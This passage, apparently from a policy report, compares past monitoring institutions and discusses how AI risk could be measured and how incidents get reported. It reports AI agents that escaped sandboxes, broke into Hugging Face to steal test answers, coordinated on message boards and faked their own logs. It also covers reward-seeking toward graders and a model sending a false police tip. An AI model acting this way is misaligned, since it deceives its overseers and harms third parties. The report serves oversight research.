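The scientific case for renewing PREDICT was also disputed. In 2018 the virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in *Nature* that a catalogue of animal viruses could not predict a pandemic, because there are too many such viruses and very few ever spread among people. They wanted governments to watch for infections in people instead. PREDICT's supporters could answer that its laboratories and trained staff were useful even if the catalogue could not predict pandemics, but no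 manufacturer needed the list of viruses by a fixed date each year.

BioWatch has lasted much longer on weaker evidence. The US government started it in 2003, after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. Samplers in more than 30 cities draw air through filters, which technicians take to laboratories to test for a few microbes that a terrorist might release. Results can take up to 36 hours. In roughly the first ten years, the laboratories reported more than a hundred positive results, none of which came from an attack. Some of the microbes, or their close relatives, occur naturally.

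In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information about the system's ability to detect an attack. The department had abandoned a faster, automated version the year before. Congress still kept funding the original, at roughly $80 million a year.

BioWatch has probably lasted partly because it has a regular budget and equipment in many cities. Officials may also have feared being the ones who switched it off shortly before an attack. As long as there is no attack, nobody can prove that the system would miss one. Whatever the reason, its survival is weak evidence of how well it works.

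### The Office of Financial Research

The closest of these precedents to AI may be the US Office of Financial Research, which monitors the financial system. Finance is man-made, firms adapt to the rules that govern them, and much of the important data is confidential. During the 2008 financial crisis, senior policymakers found that they knew too little about the financial system, especially about firms other than the heavily regulated banks, according to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?*. In 2010 Congress created the office within the Treasury to collect the missing data, mainly for a council of financial regulators.

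The U.S. Code's *Purpose and duties of the Office* gives the office the legal power to require reports from any financial company, so that it can judge whether the company or its market threatens the country's financial stability. It also lets the director subpoena a company that refuses to hand over data, and a court can enforce the subpoena.

In return, the office must keep the data secure and not publish anything confidential. Before demanding a report from a company, it must consult the company's regulator and use that regulator's information whenever possible. The director testifies to Congress every year about emerging threats, and no other official can insist on reviewing the testimony first.

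Its funding looks equally secure. A levy on large banks and some other large financial firms funds the office, so it does not need a yearly vote in Congress.

Even with these powers, the office was slow to fill one of the main gaps that had led to its creation, a lack of data on the repo market. Firms in this market borrow cash for short periods against securities such as government bonds. The office began collecting data on part of the market in 2019, nine years after its founding. In its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*, the office says a newer collection has made more than $5 trillion of repo visible, in addition to the $7 trillion regulators could already see. By those figures, regulators had been unable to see about two fifths of the market.

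The office has also had two rounds of deep cuts. *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026) reports that its workforce fell from 210 to 152 in fiscal year 2018 and that it lost another 40 positions soon afterwards. It had grown back to 205 people by January 2025, but only 109 remained that September. In March 2026 the Treasury told staff it would begin layoffs, with a target of about 70 employees, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). The office expects income from the levy to fall from $94 million in 2025 to $52 million in 2027.

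Republican critics say the office duplicates other agencies' work. Kutler also reports complaints that it exceeded its authority in gathering data and exposed firms to privacy and hacking risks, although it has never had a data breach. Several attempts in Congress to abolish the office failed. In 2025 the House passed a sharp limit on its budget as part of a larger bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that the provision could not stay in the bill.

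The Treasury was still able to shrink the office, because the levy protects it from Congress's annual budget process but not from the department that houses it. Government Executive notes that the cuts do not reduce the federal deficit, since financial firms pay for the office. One employee told the publication that the administration did not want anyone pointing out risks. The office says it is becoming more efficient and concentrating on its core work.

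More than 50 former officials and academics, including two former heads of the Federal Reserve, signed a letter defending the office in June 2025, but their support did not stop the cuts. The office's director reports to the Treasury secretary, and the office has had no Senate-confirmed director since 2022.

The office even has regular second users, such as the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which uses its data to help calculate a benchmark interest rate on which many loans depend. If such users protect a monitor, the office's data work should be cut least, but the evidence is mixed. Between 2025 and 2027 the data centre is due to lose a smaller share of its budget than the research centre (21% against 42%) but a larger share of its staff, falling from 29 to 10 while research staff fall from 40 to 24.

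### What a handful of cases can prove

Seven cases are enough to reject some general claims, since a single clear counterexample can disprove one. Asteroid tracking shows that a monitor does not need a disaster to prompt its creation, and GPHIN shows that a monitor can stop issuing warnings even when its funding is steady.

It is much harder to tell how much each condition helps. The comparison covers six features but only three lasting monitors, so many different combinations could explain why they survived. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, a flu virus has no intentions, but Indonesia's refusal to share samples in 2007 posed much the same problem as a hostile subject would.

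The choice of cases creates a further bias. Asteroid tracking, test monitoring and the influenza network are in the comparison because they lasted. Monitors that were only proposed, or that closed after two years, leave few records. If some of them also had enthusiastic users and well-prepared scientists, as they may have, these advantages matter less than they appear to. Adding failures helps only partly, because GPHIN, PREDICT, BioWatch and the Office of Financial Research were all prominent enough to attract auditors or journalists. Four of the seven cases are American, so some of the pattern may come from how Congress and federal agencies work.

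With those limits, the cases support these conditions to different degrees:

- Recurring money and no end date (strong support, though this is close to the definition of permanence). All three lasting monitors have both, and PREDICT closed when its term ended.
- A host that wants the results (moderate to strong). GPHIN fell quiet and the Office of Financial Research shrank because of decisions by the departments above them. Asteroid tracking has survived a lukewarm host, but with a very small staff.
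- Regular users who would notice if the data stopped (moderate). Vaccine makers and the Pentagon are the best examples. GPHIN had hundreds of foreign subscribers, but they did not control its budget or its rules.
- A tested method before the political opportunity arrives (moderate). The test-ban network had one. The Office of Financial Research had to develop much of its data collection after it opened.
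- A written rule for raising an alarm that managers cannot quietly change (moderate for usefulness, weak for survival). NASA's officials knew when to warn about asteroid 2024 YR4, while GPHIN's analysts lost their freedom to send alerts. BioWatch has survived without a convincing answer to what a positive result means.
- A physical signal (weak). All three lasting monitors have one, but so did PREDICT and BioWatch.
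- A disaster beforehand (weak as a requirement, moderate as a help). SARS, the anthrax letters and the 2008 crisis each led to new rules or a new monitor, but asteroid tracking grew without a comparable disaster.

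## Which measurements of AI models could serve as a risk signal?

Asteroid trackers and seismologists watch physical signals. An AI model gives off no comparable signal before it does damage, so a monitor has to rely on tests of the model's behaviour and figures from its training. Researchers already produce plenty of both, but few were designed as warnings.

### What a good signal needs

A risk signal must track harm, so that a rise in it usually means more danger. An asteroid's size and speed determine the energy of its impact, so physics connects these measurements to harm. For AI, the connection usually rests on a chain of argument, for example that a model able to do a week's programming alone could also carry out a week-long cyberattack.

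Outsiders should be able to repeat any measurement used as a risk signal. Three centres calculated the orbit of asteroid 2024 YR4 separately, so no government had to rely on NASA's estimate of the risk alone. The signal should also appear early enough for people to act on it, as asteroid warnings usually do, unlike counts of Ebola deaths.

A risk signal also has to resist gaming. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work at AI companies makes models more capable, so that a rule could limit it. They want the rule to slow progress even if companies relabel their work to escape it. Resisting gaming can conflict with repeatability. If testers publish their tasks, anyone can check the results, but developers can also train models on the answers.

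### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit research group, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. The models usually work several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of a few very slow attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores.

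METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of success:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The term h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which P is one half. If h were 12 hours and k were 1, the model would succeed at 92% of one-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks.

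A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's time-horizon estimates have become less precise as models have improved. In November 2025 METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours three months later, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR also warned then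 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

A shortage of hard tasks limits this measurement. Understanding AI points out that to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, but even the larger set had few tasks that the newest models could not do (METR 2026). Human completion times for the longest tasks are also more often guesses, because paying skilled people to work on one problem for days is expensive.

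METR published its next update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that time horizons had been doubling every four months. The older estimate was seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

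A doubling time makes it possible to estimate when models will reach a given horizon:

H(m) = H0 × 2^(m / d)

H0 is the starting horizon, m is the number of months that have passed and d is the doubling time in months. Suppose a monitor wanted to know when models would reach a horizon of 40 hours, a working week. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every four months, it would reach 40 hours in about seven months (4 × log2(40 / 12)), in September 2026. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach 40 hours in February 2027.

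The error bars on the time horizon affect the estimated date more than the choice of doubling time does. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the low end of the interval, models would reach 40 hours in about January 2027, even at the faster rate. If it was 66 hours, the high end, models had already passed 40 hours when the estimate was made. The two ends are more than 14 months of progress apart.

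The growth rate of time horizons is more robust than the estimates for individual models. METR publishes its results and code, so outsiders can check its calculations. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects only long tasks would not cancel out, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error because METR has not released the necessary data.

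Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for the models as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

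The link between time horizons and harm is looser. Unlike most work, METR's original tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons at 80% success with what OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies, and found that the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. Some of this gap may come from Naam's extrapolation, which converted scores on a different index into time horizons, but OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. In METR's new tests of judgment, AI models designed evaluations. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, though they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar".

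Coverage is also incomplete. METR says it has limited capacity and does not promise to test every important model. In the spring of 2026, its list of tested models did not include Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Some evaluations are more directly linked to harm because they test whether a model can do part of what an attacker would do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs many of them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber security tasks, up from just over a tenth in early 2024.

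In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. A full attack took 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The model was the first to complete all of them, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that the model could take over a small, poorly defended network once it was inside, but much weaker evidence that it could take over a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

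Anthropic itself tested the same model on real software, asking its models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after releasing Opus 4.6, and gave access to a limited group of organisations. A dangerous skill can therefore go from rare to routine between one model and the next, and a monitor that tested only public models would have had no warning.

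In biology, researchers have tried to measure the gap between test scores and real ability. AISI found that novices with an AI model were almost five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a workable plan for recovering a virus, which means producing live virus from its genetic material. However, producing a virus takes much more than a plan. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble this work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

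AI may still have helped the participants. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A fivefold improvement in the laboratory therefore looks unlikely, but a doubling remains possible. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Trials with people working in a real laboratory provide the best evidence about harm, but they take too long to give much warning.

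Ordinary programming has a similar gap. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

Dangerous-capability tests are hard for outsiders to repeat. Testers keep many of the questions secret, partly because a detailed biology test could itself help an attacker. Outsiders' access is also limited. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. When METR later assessed how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

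### Pretraining loss

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it attempts tasks and a grader rewards good attempts. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

L = −(1 / N) × Σ ln(p)

N is the number of fragments in the text, p is the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, and Σ sums over all the fragments. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A model that always gave the right fragment a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5, equivalent to guessing among two and a half equally likely options.

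*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that much of a model's ability comes from learning to predict text, so developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and base shared safety standards on it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures as a first step, although they help competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the measure. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

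Loss has advantages as a risk signal because it can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, well before a model's release, and because, unlike a benchmark, it has no hardest task for models to outgrow.

OpenAI's loss figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

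The cause of the change is less clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then got two years of delayed gains at once. If so, the pace should slow again. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of test text was small. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into fragments, which can affect the score unless corrected for.

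Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them. The first is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, as these OpenAI models show:

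| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-best index score. The mismatch between loss and capability is larger over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI's best time horizon rose from a few minutes to about six hours, so a monitor that tracked only loss would have missed nearly all of that increase.

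Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change the number by altering its training data or the test format. The third is that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous kind of training. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time gained by a cap to find better ways to train models.

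A neutral body could partly solve the second problem by keeping a secret text and testing every company's models on it. Each company now uses its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their loss values. Kaplan's other two objections would remain, because they concern what loss doesn't measure.

### Reward-seeking

Time horizons, capability tests and loss all concern what a model can do. A monitoring institution would also want to know what a model tends to do, since two equally capable models may not be equally dangerous.

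Reinforcement learning can produce one such tendency. Developers want a model to learn to do tasks well, but it may instead learn to do whatever earns a high score from the grader. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, so developers usually can't tell which one the model learned by watching it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then recorded whose wishes it followed. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

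All the versions came from the same run, so the training itself is the most likely cause. But this was one run of one model, and it included no safety training, so the result is weak evidence about the models companies release. A belief that researchers implant may also affect a model differently from one it picks up by itself.

The method could give early warning, since developers can use it during training. Outsiders could repeat it only if a company gave them saved versions of a model and let them retrain them. A developer could also game the test fairly easily by training a model to pass it without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. Siding with a grader is not itself harmful, but a model that does so in small matters might also do it when the stakes are high, which this experiment did not test.

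### An asteroid does not respond to being measured

Tracking an asteroid does not change its orbit, but AI developers react to measurements, especially when their reputation or a legal limit depends on them. Kaplan's warning about a cap on loss is one example. Even without a rule, progress tends to be fastest where developers concentrate their training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, looked for a recent acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found none in one of them. Models taking that test get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

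Measurements of AI go out of date much faster than seismic measurements of nuclear tests. Governments may hide their tests, but rock carries waves just as it did in 1958, so each calibrated explosion makes the next one easier to interpret. METR enlarged its set of AI tasks in January 2026, but the set was no longer adequate by May, and METR had to add longer tasks again in November.

Influenza is a closer match because the virus keeps changing, and the flu network has to examine it again before every vaccine decision. An AI monitor would need a similar routine, with a permanent budget for writing new tests as well as running old ones. But unlike flu viruses, AI models may behave differently when someone tests them.

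### The case for starting with imperfect measures

Many people in this debate accept these problems and want to begin anyway. Mowshowitz lists the faults of perplexity but still wants every leading company to publish it. He thinks the figures don't need to be comparable between companies at first, because what matters is how the figure changes across each company's own models. Cotra calls perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around.

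Companies have started publishing other figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of its research that AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Despite his objections, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and proposed tracking several measures together, including how well models can evade monitoring.

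The history of nuclear test detection partly supports them. Seismologists got better at detecting nuclear tests mostly by monitoring real ones, but their early mistakes helped keep the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty from covering underground tests.

A faulty measure can do only limited harm if it just informs people, because others can check and dispute it. If it becomes a binding limit, companies have a reason to exploit its faults. On this reasoning, time horizons and loss are ready for regular publication, but neither should be the sole basis for a limit. Tests in cyber security and biology come closest to measuring danger itself, so they deserve the most weight in a warning, provided testers have access to models before release.

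Using several measures also helps because they sometimes disagree. OpenAI's loss figures broke sharply from their earlier trend in 2026, while two indices that combine many test results did not. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that this mismatch could arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed the mismatch two weeks earlier, when the loss figures were still secret.

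## How would a monitor learn what happens inside AI companies and in use?

Astronomers can watch an asteroid without anyone's permission, but most of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. This evidence includes test results, training records, logs of what AI agents did and customers' conversations with the models. An outside monitor gets it only if a company hands it over, an employee leaks it or a model does something that other people notice.

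On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to KQED, Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the connection on 21 July. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the usual safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

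More details came out in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the agents had cooperated through message boards. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found the board, 700 joined the attack, and some faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs make monitoring harder because logs are the main record of what an agent has done.

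### What the law requires companies to report

California's act, SB 53, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them involve harm that has already happened: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. If a foreign government stole the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to death or injury. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the legislature narrowed some categories in the bill to incidents that cause actual harm.

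The fourth category, deception, applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena think the first two conditions were arguably met but the third was doubtful. They also object to the rule's design, because reports are supposed to prompt an investigation, but a developer often cannot tell whether an incident shows a higher risk until somebody has investigated it.

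| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| What companies report | Critical safety incidents | The same | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |

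New York's deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter than California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows that the report can be just as thin. It needs the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the company was using the model internally. New York's regulator may be able to ask for more later, because the law gives it broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

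The EU's AI Act has a different weakness. Lawmakers wrote its definition of a serious incident for finished AI products and never adapted it to the models inside them, as Herbosch (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The definition covers deaths and serious injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a purely digital break-in might not count. Serious cybersecurity breaches do count under the Commission's guidelines and under a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed, but neither binds a court. The code also sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for disrupted infrastructure to fifteen for some other harms, with five for a cybersecurity breach.

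OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an earlier case in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. Herbosch writes that some of these packages tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI says its agents were doing harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. Independent researchers revealed the episode in September, and the Commission then confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

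European officials can demand more information than a company volunteers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

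The public has learned very little from these laws so far. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised totals, which may be tiny, but only from January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the California act. The AI Act does not require the Commission to publish the reports it receives.

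LawAI, a legal research group, has proposed a longer list for California. Developers would report any theft of unreleased weights, escape from controls or autonomous cyberattack, whether or not it does harm. They would also report near misses, events in which an AI system could have caused harm but did not. The advantage is that a company can observe most of these events without first judging how much they add to catastrophic risk.

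In November, California's state government recommended broader incident reporting, along with independent testing throughout a model's training and use. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. The legislature has not yet acted on the recommendations.

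### What companies disclose by choice

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from voluntary disclosure. On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model had gained access to real systems during cyber security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, which nobody outside the company could have done, and found four models that had reached the open internet this way. One had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

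On 9 October Anthropic published a broader account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

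In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

California's 15-day reporting deadline would have made no difference, because the tip injured nobody and Anthropic had no duty to report it. The deadline also starts only when a company discovers an incident, so it doesn't help when one goes unnoticed for weeks. LawAI therefore wants developers to be legally required to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without that requirement, a company that looks less carefully for incidents has fewer to report.

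Voluntary reports have been much more detailed than the law requires, but companies decide what to investigate and when to publish. Being honest may also hurt them because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. In September OpenAI announced a framework for reporting incidents faster, but it can change that framework whenever it likes.

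Developers are also the main source of information on how customers misuse their models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. An outside monitor would have had trouble spotting the campaign, because each victim could see only the attack on its own systems.

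### Public databases

Two well-known databases collect reports of AI incidents from around the world. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit organisation, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports that describe the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in news articles. Anyone can search both, and neither depends on companies' cooperation.

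Both rely heavily on the press. That works fairly well for a fatal driverless car crash or a fraud that uses a cloned voice, because these have victims who talk to reporters. It works badly for an agent that escapes its sandbox and is back inside within a day. Unofficial sources sometimes come first, as they often do with disease outbreaks. The victim was the first public source on the Hugging Face attack, and independent researchers were the first on RubyGems.

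A rise in the number of entries is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that newspapers have become more interested in it. To tell the first two explanations apart, a monitor would need to divide the number of incidents by some measure of use, such as the number of tasks that agents perform, and the companies have those figures too.

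### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Astronomers can estimate what share of the large near-Earth objects they have found. For incidents, a monitor could borrow capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two lists of incidents can stand in for the two catches:

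N = (A × B) / M

N is the estimated total number of incidents, A and B are the numbers on each list, and M is the number on both. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 are on both. The first list includes 12 of the 40 incidents on the second, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, the total is about 200. Together the lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, or about 44% of the estimated total.

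This estimate is rough even under ideal conditions. With an overlap of only 12, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 120 to 265 incidents.

The bigger problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers violate this assumption. Both pick up famous incidents and miss obscure ones, so the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too small. Suppose there were 200 incidents but the lists shared 24 instead of 12. The formula would estimate a total of 100, so a monitor using the 76 incidents on the lists would think it had found 76% of all incidents when it had found only 38%.

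The formula can also give too high a total. This happens when the lists share few entries because one covers mainly harm to the public and the other mainly escapes during testing. It also happens when editors fail to recognise that two entries describe the same event.

A better pair would be a press-based list and the confidential reports companies send to a regulator, although a company may well report an incident because journalists have found it. Someone would also have to match the incidents one by one, which is impossible with the anonymised totals California plans to publish. The state's staff could do the matching, but only if companies had to report enough incidents.

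### Unreleased models and internal use

A developer may use a model internally for months, often with fewer safeguards, before the public can use it. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between the best internal models and the best public ones to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. A monitor would then learn less and less about the most advanced models from public databases and tests of released models.

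The one provision for this in California's act requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. LawAI points out that this covers only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a company can reduce what it has to report by doing fewer of them. The summaries are confidential, and the act does not authorise the office to share them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the risk assessments public.

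The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. But the AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and it is unclear whether the Act covers purely internal ones. The model that did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased and never meant for the public. Herbosch argues that OpenAI still had to report the attack because the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale during it. A future attack might involve only internal models, and this argument would not apply to it.

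Outside investigators can fill part of the gap if the company gives them access. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour, and much of what the public knows about the message board and the faked logs comes from that work. OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had handled the incident. As a result, the report explains much more about the agents than about OpenAI.

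Mandatory inspection would remove the need to bargain over such terms. Illinois has gone furthest in the United States, with a law signed in July 2026 that requires developers to have an independent body audit their safety practices, according to Dunne (2026). California's SB 53 has no such requirement. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check what they say. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objects that the act has no systematic way of checking, so enforcement depends on press reports, the attorney general's suspicions and tips from insiders.

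### Whistleblowers

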